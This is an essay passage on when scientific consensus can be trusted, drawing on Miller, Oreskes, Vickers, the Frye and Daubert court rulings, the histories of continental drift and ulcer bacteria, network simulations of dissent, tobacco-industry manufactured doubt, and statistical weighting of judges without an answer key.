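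Tucker later dealt with this by borrowing a method from statistics, comparing the experts with people who are subject to the same influences but lack the expertise. If climate scientists agree about warming much more than other people of the same nationality, politics and income do, those shared traits can't explain the difference. This is a good way to rule out biases that experts bring from outside, but it does less to rule out biases that come with the training. For example, astrologers agree about birth charts far more than their neighbours do because they all learned astrology.

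### Miller's conditions and the tobacco studies

Miller thinks knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when the consensus meets three conditions, which concern what people agree on, what evidence they have and who they are. A consensus can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

*Social calibration* requires the experts to mean the same thing by their terms and to share basic assumptions, including standards of evidence. According to the sociologist Saul Halfon, the consensus document from the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo left terms such as "reproductive rights" open to different readings. That let governments with very different views act as if they agreed, but their signatures aren't evidence for any particular claim about population.

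*Apparent consilience of evidence* requires that different kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion and that nobody ignores or suppresses evidence against it. If two microscopes that work on different principles show the same pattern in a sample, neither is likely to have created it. Miller asks only for apparent consilience because scientists have no agreed method for weighing different kinds of evidence against each other. Medical researchers, for example, commonly rank randomised trials above studies that only observe patients, but different versions of the ranking can lead to different conclusions from the same studies. Choosing a version because most researchers use it would mean relying on one consensus to test another.

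*Social diversity* requires that the people who agree differ from one another in relevant ways. Miller's imaginary consensus on passive smoking fails this condition. It can meet the other two, since population studies and chemical studies both seem to show that passive smoking is harmless, and the researchers all mean the same thing by "passive smoking". Learning that tobacco companies paid for the studies doesn't change the data, but it provides a better explanation of the agreement: the industry rewarded researchers who produced evidence in its favor, and that evidence persuaded everyone else.

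Miller would trust the consensus more if it included publicly funded researchers and non-smokers. He also wants diversity more generally, to guard against influences that nobody has thought of, much as random assignment in a drug trial guards against unknown differences between patients. One of his examples is how biologists described fertilisation. The anthropologist Emily Martin argued that they cast the sperm as an active hero and the egg as a sleeping beauty, and so overlooked what the egg does. Textbooks said that the sperm drives itself into the egg with its tail, but the tail seems too weak for that, and the egg helps to bring the sperm in.

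Jacob Stegenga, a philosopher of science, thinks more rigorous methods of assessing evidence could serve the same purpose as diversity, and that too much diversity makes agreement harder to reach. Miller replies in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024) that a uniform group may not know what it is missing. This is true, but the tobacco example supports only a narrower kind of diversity. A panel of men and women of every age and nationality would be no better if tobacco companies paid them all. Only differences that test a particular rival explanation matter, so an outsider needs some idea of what the rival explanations are.

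Miller's definition of consensus also raises a difficulty. Steve Fuller objected that people who interpret a theory differently may have reasons for it that contradict each other, which would make the group irrational even if each member is consistent. Miller answers that members of a consensus need only accept a claim, that is, agree to let it stand as the group's position and to reason from it. This definition answers Fuller's objection, but it weakens the case for using consensus as a test of truth, because people can accept a claim without vouching for it. In the eighteenth century, some of the scientists who explained heat by caloric, a fluid that does not exist, thought it was real, while others treated it only as a useful device.

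### Looking at the evidence or at the community

It might seem more direct to examine the theory itself. In 2007 the historian Naomi Oreskes defended the consensus on human-caused climate change by arguing that the theory has five hallmarks of good science:

- Observations support it.
- It has made successful predictions.
- It has survived attempts to refute it.
- Different kinds of evidence agree with it.
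- It explains what scientists observe.

Miller objects that this makes the number of scientists who accept a theory irrelevant to its credibility. If only a minority accepted the same theory and most preferred a rival without the five hallmarks, the minority theory would still be more credible by Oreskes's reasoning. And a layperson who could judge whether a theory had the hallmarks would hardly need to ask what scientists think.

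The hallmarks can also mislead. In the early nineteenth century the German anatomist J. F. Meckel predicted that human embryos would have gill slits, because he thought that embryos pass through the forms of lower animals as they develop. Observers later found structures like these, but his theory was wrong. *Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science* makes the related point that a successful prediction shows at most that a hypothesis is partly true. Scientists may learn only much later which part they needed to make the prediction.

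Stegenga also concentrates on evidence, but he focuses on how experts use it to reach agreement. He thinks experts should include all the available evidence, assess it by several relevant criteria, and use methods that limit how far their judgements can differ. Miller groups Stegenga with Oreskes, but the charge of idleness seems weaker against Stegenga. An outsider who can't assess a trial may still be able to find out whether a panel left out all the unpublished ones. If it didn't, and its methods left little room for interpretation, she can learn something from the panel's agreement that she couldn't have worked out from the studies herself.

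Other philosophers judge a consensus mainly by the community that reached it. Helen Longino argues that agreement counts as knowledge only if the community has public venues for criticism, responds to that criticism, shares public standards for judging theories, and gives everyone with the relevant ability and expertise an equal right to take part. These norms are meant to expose assumptions that everyone in a group would otherwise take for granted. Laypeople who don't understand the science can still check, at least roughly, whether a community follows these norms.

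Alvin Goldman objected in 2002 that Longino's norms are either too loose or too strict. Creationists with their own peer-reviewed journals could claim to meet a loose version, while evolutionary biologists who refuse to debate creationists would fail a strict one. Longino answers that a community must represent the full variety of perspectives and treat each as capable of a serious challenge, which creationists don't do.

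Miller thinks this reply misses a deeper problem. Imagine two communities that follow the same norms impeccably and both start with theory T. In one, somebody thinks of a better theory, R, and the community adopts it. In the other, nobody thinks of R, and good criticism can only deal with alternatives that somebody has thought of, so the community keeps T. Longino's account implies that both communities have knowledge, although T and R can't both be true.

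By 2019 Oreskes had moved much closer to Longino. She now asks whether a community includes people with different perspectives and backgrounds, has used different methods, has given dissenters a proper hearing, and can criticise itself. Miller used to reject accounts like this because a good process can have a bad outcome. He now thinks they complement his own, because finding out whether the evidence really agrees requires knowing how scientists produced it and which alternatives they considered.

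### How often is a consensus justified?

Solomon thinks scientists should all agree on a theory only when it has all the empirical success and its rivals have none, which is rare. By her definition, a theory has empirical success when it achieves something that depends on how the world is, such as a correct prediction or a working technology. She thinks scientists' reasons for favouring theories should be spread in proportion to those successes. If one theory has most of the successes and a rival has a few, those few should draw some scientists to the rival.

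This is a good argument about how to divide up research, but it shows less about what outsiders should believe. It would have been useful for a few more laboratories to look for bacteria in stomachs in 1970, even if the acid theory was the better bet. But a patient then needed to know which theory was more likely to be true, and he couldn't have learned that from a fair division of laboratories between the two.

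Solomon's criticism of organised consensus-making is more practical. The American National Institutes of Health used to gather experts to issue consensus statements on medical questions. She argued in 2015 that such a statement is premature if the evidence is insufficient and redundant if it is already clear, and that the institutes usually missed the short period in between. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel had defended such conferences, arguing that they can answer policy questions that ordinary research doesn't raise. For example, a trial may show how much a screening test reduces deaths, but researchers still have to decide at what age to recommend it.

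### The 95 per cent rule

The philosopher Peter Vickers is far more optimistic. In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), he advises people to ask whether the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and whether at least 95 per cent of it would call the claim a scientific fact. They should not try to analyse the scientific evidence themselves. He says that no claim meeting these criteria has ever been overturned. His book *Identifying Future-Proof Science* defends the same rule at length.

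The rule treats agreement as a sign of evidence, not a substitute for it. Durham University's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* explains that scientists reach this level of agreement only when they have a huge amount of evidence, so their agreement is the best available proxy for spending several decades studying all of it. The claim that the earth has an iron core, for example, passes this test.

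The historical record would be strong evidence if it were long enough. If 300 unrelated claims had met the criteria and none had failed, a failure rate much above 1 per cent would be unlikely. But the diversity condition shortens the record a great deal. Physicists at the end of the nineteenth century were very confident of claims that relativity and quantum mechanics overturned, but Vickers does not count this as a counterexample because about 99 per cent of those physicists were men, so the community was not diverse. He admits that this may look like an easy way out, and it does, because he would have to show that the lack of women left physics without some relevant perspective. His reply also means that almost nothing before the twentieth century can count for or against the rule, and claims that qualified only recently have had little time to fail.

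The ulcer case shows how hard the record is to check. Whether it counts against Vickers depends on whether 95 per cent of the world's gastroenterologists in 1970 would have called the acid theory an established fact, and it is too late to ask them. (Vickers has since begun surveying living scientists, which should make the rule easier to test in future.)

Scientists also differ from one another in how they use the word "fact". Some who don't doubt evolution still avoid calling it "true", so a survey may partly measure their choice of words. A layperson without a survey has to look for signs of debate at conferences and in journals, and may not know which ones matter. Deciding who belongs to the relevant community is also difficult. In May 2020 Israel's National Security Council asked a panel made up mostly of physicists how the country should leave lockdown. Miller notes that their record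 in physics was no reason to credit them with knowledge of the coronavirus.

Vickers recognises that the rule would stop working if scientists tried to satisfy it. A community that knew it needed 95 per cent agreement could reach it by silencing people, so he jokes that the book should be kept from scientists. The rule also depends on science continuing to work in roughly the same way.

Vickers offers 95 per cent agreement only as a sufficient condition, so a claim that falls short may still be true. That makes the rule safer but less useful, because it gives no answer on most questions that informed people still dispute. It is most helpful when scientists agree on a question that divides the public.

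### Consensus in court

A court can't wait for 95 per cent of experts to agree. A judge or jury with no scientific training may have to decide whether a drug injured a child when each side's expert sounds convincing.

For much of the twentieth century, American courts relied on a rule from *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted to show that he had passed an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. The court of appeals excluded the result because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. Judges applying this rule don't have to assess the science themselves, but they must decide which field to ask. Courts admitted bite-mark comparisons for decades, partly because the dentists who made them believed in them. Those dentists were vouching for their own practice, much like astrologers who certify one another. In 2023 the National Institute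 of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, found that bite-mark analysis lacked a sufficient scientific foundation.

The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts, though not in every state, with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993). Two children had been born with limb defects after their mothers took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. More than thirty published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, had not found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on animal and laboratory studies, comparisons of Bendectin's chemical structure with those of other drugs, and reanalyses of the published data. The lower courts excluded their testimony because other scientists didn't generally accept their methods.

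The Supreme Court told judges to assess reliability for themselves. General acceptance among scientists became one consideration among several, along with whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether it has gone through peer review, and how often the technique errs. The court quoted Popper on falsifiability, and Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that he didn't know what this meant and suspected that some other judges wouldn't either. The case went back to the court of appeals, which excluded the experts again but complained that it now had to settle disputes between well-qualified scientists about their own subject.

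*Daubert* therefore has the same weakness as Oreskes's hallmarks, because it requires people to judge evidence that they need experts to judge for them. A 2023 amendment to the federal rule on expert testimony made the judge's duty more explicit by requiring the side offering an expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not to be reliable.

Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposed in 2022 that courts defer to scientific consensus instead of judging the science themselves. Under his "consensus rule", a jury would decide whether the relevant scientific community believes that Bendectin causes birth defects, and adopt that community's answer. Courts applying *Frye* used acceptance to decide which evidence a jury could hear, whereas Cheng would use it to decide the scientific question itself. Jurors are much better equipped to find out what a group of people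 believes than to interpret a study of birth defects.

A civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely than not, while scientists usually want much stronger evidence before they accept that a drug causes harm. Suppose the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that a drug injured a child, and most scientists would call the matter unproven. The family should win by the court's ordinary standard, but they would presumably lose under a rule that required a consensus in their favour. A court could reduce this problem by asking the experts how likely they think it is that the drug caused the injury.

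Cheng's rule would also be only as reliable as the consensus. In a 2016 paper on the Bendectin litigation, Miller argued that the agreement on the drug's safety was not knowledge-based and that the courts were wrong to defer to it. The families' experts cited animal studies that seemed to conflict with the studies of patients, and under Miller's conditions that conflict at least needed explaining. More generally, Miller warns that scientific and other influences can together produce a consensus too early, which courts and governments then treat as settled.

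Still, evidence from patients was the better guide to the drug's effects in patients, and in 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the same combination of ingredients for morning sickness. That makes the courts' decision look better than Miller's analysis would suggest, though it doesn't refute him, since he allows that a consensus can be true without being knowledge-based. A judge who followed his advice would also have had to work out what explained the scientists' agreement, which may be as hard for a layperson as judging the studies.

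Somebody also has to tell the court what the consensus is. The Federal Judicial Center, which trains federal judges, published a new edition of its reference manual on scientific evidence at the end of 2025. In February 2026 it removed the chapter on climate science after Republican state attorneys general complained that it took sides on questions at issue in current lawsuits. A judge who wanted to follow the scientific consensus on climate would then have had to learn it elsewhere, quite possibly from the parties' own experts.

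## Dissent and the correction of a mistaken consensus

A consensus can be diverse, uncoerced and supported by several kinds of evidence, and still be wrong. When nothing can certify the answer, the correction has to start with somebody who disagrees. But most people who reject a scientific consensus are mistaken, and some do it for money. A community needs a way to hear the few who are right without letting the others stall it forever.

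### Continental drift

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and similar fossils and rocks turn up on both sides of the Atlantic. Geologists had usually explained the fossils by supposing that land between the continents had sunk. But gravity measurements suggested that continents float on denser rock, so the land between them couldn't simply have turned into sea floor.

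Most American geologists rejected continental drift. The usual explanation is that nobody could say what would move a continent, but Oreskes calls this false in *Continental Drift*. Around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that radioactive heat drives slow currents in the rock below the crust, and that these currents carry the continents along. Geologists read his papers widely, and his explanation is close to the one they accept today.

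Oreskes blames commitments that Americans already held before the debate. They thought a good scientist weighs several hypotheses against the observations, and Wegener seemed to have started with his theory and then looked for support. American surveyors had predicted the strength of gravity across the country very precisely, using a model of the crust that seemed incompatible with drift. Geologists also relied on the present to interpret the past, for instance by inferring ancient climates from fossils, and such inferences would be less reliable if continents moved.

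In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed another explanation of the fossils, that narrow strips of land like the isthmus of Panama had once joined the continents and later sunk. The only evidence for most of these strips was the fossils themselves, but the idea satisfied American geologists for two decades. In 1944 Willis called drift a "fairytale" (quoted in O'Hara, *Continental Drift*, 2018).

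Geologists elsewhere had the same evidence and were often more receptive. Dutch geologists working in what is now Indonesia embraced the idea of moving continents because it made sense of the islands. Most Italian geologists rejected the idea, and Frankel reports in *The continental drift controversy* that the belief in fixed continents stayed popular in Australia until the mid-1960s. A survey of American geologists in 1940 would have found something close to a consensus, even though geologists worldwide disagreed. This supports Vickers's advice to ask whether a community is international. The Americans had learned the same methods and trusted the same model of the crust, so their errors weren't independent.

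The dispute reopened in the 1950s, when two groups of British physicists studied old rocks to learn about the earth's magnetic field. Many rocks record the direction of the field as they form. The old directions didn't match today's poles, so either the poles or the continents had moved. If only the poles had moved, rocks of the same age on every continent would point to the same ancient pole, and by the late 1950s it was fairly clear that they didn't.

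The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's currents and proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. If he was right, the sea floor should carry parallel stripes of rock magnetised in opposite directions, because the earth's magnetic field has reversed many times. The US Navy had been paying for sea-floor surveys for military reasons, and by 1966 scientists had found the stripes in data from such surveys. Within a few years nearly all earth scientists accepted that continents move.

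Opinion on continental drift changed much too quickly after 1966 for deaths and retirements to explain it. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, and the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys did reject drift until his death in 1989. But the Canadian J. Tuzo Wilson, who had argued against drift in the 1950s, was one of its leading advocates a decade later. New evidence ended the dispute, though much of it came from newcomers who were trying to answer a different question. Oreskes adds that geologists had loosened their older commitments by then, which made the evidence easier to accept.

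### The stain that hid the bacteria

People usually blame the long neglect of bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers on a 1954 study by the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, which seemed to refute the bacterial theory. Palmer examined stomach tissue from 1,180 people and found no bacteria living in it, but he used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. Two researchers had pointed out in 1940 that a silver stain works better, and Palmer even cited their paper.

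The size of the study made it look stronger than it was, because examining more people doesn't help when the same stain hides the bacteria in all of them. Suppose a doctor gave the bacterial theory a 20 per cent chance before reading the study. If Palmer's method would have missed the bacteria 90 per cent of the time, his result should have lowered that chance only to about 18 per cent. If it would have missed them 5 per cent of the time, the chance should have fallen to about 1 per cent.

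But Palmer may not have changed many minds, because the bacterial theory seems to have had little support even before his study. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) reports a search of 162 English-language articles on the causes of ulcers from the preceding decade. Only four mention bacteria as a possible cause, while some form of the word "acid" appears in 145. The articles are mostly American, so researchers elsewhere may have been more interested in the theory.

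Radomski and colleagues describe several reasons for the decline of the bacterial theory of ulcers. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others couldn't repeat their results. One early researcher traced ulcers to infections around the mouth and recommended removing the infected parts. In the 1940s surgeons began cutting the nerve that makes the stomach release acid, which often worked, and the high rate of ulcers among soldiers drew attention to stress. If hardly anybody still cared about bacteria, it is less surprising that nobody checked Palmer's stain.

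A few doctors departed from the consensus. In Greece, John Lykoudis began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success. He couldn't get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him.

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, saw curved bacteria in a sample of stomach tissue and used a silver stain to see them better. Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor, joined him two years later. Marshall infected himself in 1984 and developed an inflamed stomach but no ulcer, so the experiment showed less than people often suppose. Treatment trials were much better evidence. Ulcers usually came back after patients stopped taking acid-reducing drugs, but they seldom did once antibiotics had cleared the infection. In 1994 a National Institutes of Health consensus conference, one of a series that Solomon later criticised, recommended antibiotics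 for infected patients.

As with continental drift, the change took new evidence and people from outside the leading group. The old theory's failures also helped, since specialists were already admitting in 1978 that their drugs controlled ulcers without curing them.

### Can scientists share results too quickly?

Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used a computer simulation to show how sharing results could lead a group into error. Imagine ten clinicians who know that treatment A works 50 per cent of the time. Treatment B is new. It really works 50.1 per cent of the time, but all they know is that the figure is either 50.1 or 49.9. Each clinician starts with a random degree of belief that B is better, and then they repeat three steps:

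1. Each clinician gives 1,000 patients the treatment she thinks is better, B if her belief is above 0.5 and otherwise A.
2. She tells her neighbours in the network how her patients did.
3. Everyone updates their beliefs on the results they have seen, using Bayes's rule.

If s of the 1,000 patients who get B recover, the odds that B is better change by a factor of

(0.501/0.499)^(2s − 1,000).

Results from A change nothing, since everybody already knows how well it works.

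B is only slightly better than A, so luck matters a great deal. In about 46 per cent of batches, fewer than half the patients will recover, which makes B look worse than A. If only 475 recover, the odds in favour of B fall by about 18 per cent. A clinician who was 54 per cent confident in B drops to 49 per cent and switches to A.

When every clinician is connected to every other, a few unlucky early batches of results for B reach all ten at once. If everyone switches to A, nobody produces more evidence about B, and the mistake persists. When the clinicians are arranged in a ring and each talks only to her two neighbors, those on the far side haven't seen the bad results. They go on using B, and their results can persuade the others to return to it. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right.

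Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) ran the simulation with many other settings and found that this benefit appears only when the question is hard. In groups of ten, it vanished once B worked at least 52.5 per cent of the time. In groups of 100 with Zollman's original success rates, rings always found the better treatment but took 1,977 rounds on average. Fully connected groups took 20 rounds and were right 99.12 per cent of the time. Few patients would accept a delay about a hundred times as long for a gain of 0.88 percentage points. Isolation helped more when batches were smaller, so running larger studies may be a better remedy than talking less.

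Limiting communication between scientists can also do harm. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner added an agent who never learns and always promotes one view, much as a company might. Rosenstock and colleagues report that better-connected groups do better in this case, presumably because each honest scientist has more honest results to weigh against the biased ones. Connections also help when scientists sometimes try the treatment they think is worse. A community could therefore share all its results and still guard against a mistaken consensus by keeping a few people working on the unpopular option.

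How long dissent lasts matters. In a later version of the model, stubborn starting beliefs protected well-connected groups from unlucky early results. But when scientists were both very stubborn and poorly connected, many groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn that measures to preserve disagreement can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

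Zollman later offered ulcer research as a real example of his effect, with Palmer's study as the unlucky batch of data. If Radomski and colleagues are right that researchers had dropped the bacterial theory before Palmer published, the example fails. Radomski and colleagues suspect that good examples are rare, since a mistake that many scientists read about also attracts many critics. Continental drift isn't a good example either, because American geologists had seen plenty of evidence for the theory and disliked it for other reasons. So the model shows one way a community could go wrong, but it is a poor reason to tell scientists to withhold their results.

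### Manufactured doubt

The big American tobacco companies are a real example of Holman and Bruner's biased agent. By late 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the heads of the companies met a public relations firm to plan a response. In January 1954 they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers in which they questioned the evidence and promised to pay for research. "Doubt is our product," an executive at one of the companies wrote in a 1969 memo.

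The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the method from tobacco to climate change in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). Some of the same people were involved in both. Frederick Seitz, a distinguished physicist, ran a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds and later helped found an institute that disputed global warming. The Global Climate Coalition, a group of oil, coal and car companies, kept casting doubt on climate science after its own advisers had written in 1995 that the basic science was "well established and cannot be denied". According to Miller, Oreskes and Conway concluded that climate scepticism came from politically motivated people outside the scientific community.

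This kind of campaign exploits people who judge a claim by how many others dispute it. Paid dissent also lacks the value that Dellsén sees in a small minority. Miller proposes looking for the best explanation of the dissent as well as of the consensus. If money best explains why some people disagree, and knowledge still best explains why the rest agree, an outsider can disregard the dissenters.

### Four conditions, tested on passive smoking

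Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, wanted a way to identify harmful dissent without having to guess at motives. Any standard of proof balances two mistakes, accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one. When the claim is that a product does harm, the first mistake hurts the people who make it and the second hurts the public. Biddle and Leuschner hold that dissent from a claim is harmful if it meets all four of these conditions:

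- Wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- It protects producers from mistakes at the public's expense.
- The risks to producers and the risks to the public fall largely on different people.

Passive smoking is a good test case. At the end of 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that other people's smoke causes lung cancer, and estimated that these cancers killed about 3,000 American nonsmokers a year. In the American studies that the agency combined, women who had never smoked were about 19 per cent more likely to get the disease if their husbands smoked. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz, who studied the tobacco industry's internal documents, reported in 2001 that Philip Morris had promoted rules of "good epidemiology" under which such a finding would count only if the risk at least doubled.

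The campaign easily meets three of the conditions. Many people would die if regulators wrongly rejected the claim. Under the company's rule, even a perfect study of ten million people could not show that a 19 per cent increase was real. The deaths would be among nonsmokers, while the company risked losing sales.

The condition about established standards is harder to apply. Epidemiologists had no rule that a risk must double, so Philip Morris was asking for something unusual. But the agency had also used a 90 per cent confidence interval, when 95 per cent is more common. It argued that nobody expected smoke to prevent cancer, so it needed to test only for harm. In 1998 a federal judge sided with the tobacco industry, though an appeals court later threw out the ruling because it found that courts couldn't review the report. I think the agency had the better argument, but seeing why requires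 some statistics, and the condition was meant to let outsiders avoid judging the science.

*On epistemically detrimental dissent*, a later article, argues that severe consequences and hidden agendas only make harmful dissent easier to produce, while skewed science and effective publicity matter in every case. This seems right about creationism, which misleads many people without protecting any product. But applying this account still requires someone to decide which science is skewed.

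### The case against policing dissent

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann think it is a mistake to try to suppress bad dissent. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, they call targeting it "both misguided and dangerous". As Miller explains their position, demanding a united scientific front before a government may act misrepresents science, and may also silence honest critics and set a standard that science can seldom meet.

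Wegener's treatment shows that the danger is real. American geologists called drift unscientific because it broke their rules of method, so a policy of excluding whatever violates established standards would have excluded him. Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions, applied together, would not have excluded him, since being wrong about the continents would hardly have hurt anyone in 1925. That is a reason to insist on all four, and to be suspicious of anyone who relies only on the one about standards.

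De Melo-Martín and Intemann are also right that doubt is most profitable when everyone is waiting for a consensus. Miller reports a similar point from the philosopher Kirstin Borgerson, that companies have less reason to manufacture doubt if people distinguish the certainty they need to act from the certainty they need to know. For example, if a city bans smoking in restaurants because the risk is probably real, a tobacco company has little reason to hire another dissenter.

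Their objection is weaker against disclosing who funded dissenting research than against suppressing it. After disclosure, readers can still read the study and judge it for themselves. Disclosure can be unfair to an honest scientist with an industry grant, but she can respond by showing her data.

### Agreeing that the argument was fair

John Beatty studied the geneticists' hidden disagreement over radiation. In 2010, he and Alfred Moore proposed that a scientific community should aim for agreement that it deliberated adequately, instead of agreement on the answer. If even the dissenters accept that the deliberation was adequate, the majority's theory can stand as the group's view. They also think that good deliberation requires people who sincerely hold the minority view, presumably because someone only playing devil's advocate gives up too soon.

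Suppose seven of nine doctors conclude that a drug damages the liver. The other two write that they still disagree, but that their colleagues read all their evidence and answered every objection. An outsider learns more from this statement than from the majority's assurance that the discussion was fair, because the dissenters have a reason to complain if it wasn't. The proposal resembles the rough consensus used by internet engineers, except that the objectors, rather than the chair, decide whether the group has answered their objections.

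It would have given a useful warning about continental drift. Reginald Daly of Harvard, the theory's strongest American defender, urged his colleagues to take up the question, but few did, so he could hardly have agreed that they had deliberated adequately. For ulcers, it would probably have given no warning, because almost nobody was left to complain that the field had neglected bacteria.

Manufactured dissent is a more serious problem. A tobacco company will never concede that the discussion was adequate, so the proposal would let it block agreement on the procedure just as it blocks agreement on the answer. The community would have to decide whose complaints to count, and people who disagree about the science will often disagree about that too. Miller thinks it is not yet clear whether the idea can work in practice. The proposal seems most useful on a panel whose members have accepted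 one another as judges before they know the result.

### When to reopen a question

A question should be reopened for new evidence, or for an old objection that nobody has answered, whoever raises it. This rule would have admitted the 1940 warning about stains and excluded repeated requests for more research on tobacco. A rule based on the number of dissenters would have done the opposite, because almost nobody supported the bacterial hypothesis in 1954, while the tobacco companies could afford to hire many scientists.

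To apply such a rule, people need a record of the objections and the replies. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* recommends that expert committees publish minority reports and dissenting opinions, as the US Supreme Court does. With a record like that, a reader of Palmer's study could have seen that the warning about stains was still unanswered. Readers could also see when a company was repeating an objection that scientists had already answered.

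Objectors and defenders of the consensus should both have to say what result would change their minds. Otherwise a company that objects can respond to every study by asking for another, and the community that holds the consensus can explain away any evidence against it.

The cost of looking matters as well. Let p be the chance that the consensus is wrong, q the chance that a proposed check would reveal the mistake if there is one, g the value of correcting it and c the cost of the check. The check is worthwhile if

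p × q × g > c.

If there is a 2 per cent chance that doctors are wrong about ulcers, a 50 per cent chance that a new test would reveal the error, and a gain of $100 million from better treatment, the test is worth up to $1 million. Examining some tissue with a silver stain costs far less. Repeating Palmer's study with its original stain would be a waste of money at almost any price, because it would have almost no chance of revealing the error.

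The people who built the consensus shouldn't be the only ones to estimate these numbers, since they are likely to set p too low. Regular surveys could give outsiders a rough check. In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues describe asking 20,085 scientists in 12 countries in 2023 whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. They received 6,807 answers to this one-question survey, which they designed to be repeated indefinitely. Surveys like this could have revealed the split between countries over drift, but would have been little help with ulcers, where opinion moved only after Warren and Marshall had found the bacteria.

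Reopening a question shouldn't suspend decisions already based on the answer. A smoking ban can stay in force while scientists re-examine the evidence for it, so a company doesn't gain several more years of sales by securing a new review.

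## Weighting judges when there is no answer key

People who combine judgements want to give better judges more weight, and they can often identify those judges without an answer key. If judges make their errors independently, the rates at which they agree with one another are enough to work out how good each one is.

Suppose three doctors look at the same few thousand X-rays and record whether each shows a fracture. Nobody knows the right answers. Doctors 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of the X-rays, doctors 1 and 3 on 70 per cent, and doctors 2 and 3 on 65 per cent. Assume that their errors are independent and that each doctor's chance of being wrong is the same whether or not there is a fracture.

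Two doctors with competences p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

To simplify this, write a = 2p − 1 for each doctor, so that a is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. For each pair, write c = 2 × (agreement rate) − 1. A little algebra then shows that c is the product of the pair's two a's:

- a₁ × a₂ = 0.48
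- a₁ × a₃ = 0.40
- a₂ × a₃ = 0.30

Multiplying the top two lines and dividing by the bottom one gives a₁² = 0.64. If a₁ is 0.8, then a₂ is 0.6 and a₃ is 0.5, so the doctors are right 90, 80 and 75 per cent of the time.

But a₁ could also be −0.8, which makes the competences 10, 20 and 25 per cent. On this reading the doctors are usually wrong, and most of the X-rays on which they agree to see a fracture show healthy bones. They would still agree exactly as often, so the data can't rule this out, and we have to assume that the doctors beat chance. (Assuming it about one of them is enough, since the products then make the other two a's positive.)

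The doctors' competences determine how much each vote is worth. If half the X-rays show fractures, doctor 1's opinion carries odds of 9 to 1, doctor 2's 4 to 1 and doctor 3's 3 to 1. When the doctors split two to one, the odds that the majority is right are 36 to 3 (about 92 per cent) if doctor 3 is outvoted, but only 12 to 9 (about 57 per cent) if doctor 1 is. Doctor 1 could overrule the other two only if she were right more than 12 times in 13.

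All of this depends on the doctors making their mistakes independently. Suppose doctors 2 and 3 trained together and share some mistakes, so that they agree 80 per cent of the time instead of 65. The same calculation now gives competences of about 78, 92 and 85 per cent, which makes the best doctor look like the worst. With only three doctors, the error would go unnoticed, because three competences can be chosen to match the three agreement rates. A fourth doctor would help, because four competences would then have to match six agreement rates, and there may be no set of four that does.

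### Dawid and Skene's method

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene dealt with a more general version of this problem in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They wanted to estimate how often the people who compile medical records make mistakes, without knowing the patients' true responses.

Their method allows more than two possible answers and gives each judge a table of error rates instead of a single competence score. For example, a cautious doctor might report 95 per cent of real fractures but also report a fracture in 20 per cent of healthy bones. When she reports a fracture, the odds in favour of one rise by a factor of 95/20, or just under 5. When she reports none, the odds against one rise by a factor of 80/5, or 16. A single score would not show that her negative reports are stronger evidence than her positive ones.

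The calculation usually starts by treating the majority vote as a provisional answer key. It then repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

1. Estimate each doctor's error rates by comparing her answers with the provisional key.
2. Use those error rates, and how common fractures seem to be, to work out the probability of a fracture in each X-ray. These probabilities become the new key.

This can work even though it looks circular, since doctors who side with the majority gain weight and so help to define the next key. The example of the three doctors shows why. When the assumptions hold, the pattern of agreement fits only one set of competences and its mirror image, in which right and wrong are swapped. Starting from the majority vote chooses between the two by assuming that most judges beat chance.

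The gains over a simple vote can be modest. A 2021 tutorial at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, describes a test in which the method labelled about 93 per cent of items correctly, three percentage points more than a majority vote. The standard calculation can also give one judge far too much weight. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* points out that it often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in the 1979 paper. If a doctor's estimated rate of false alarms is 0, her report of a fracture settles the question however many colleagues disagree.

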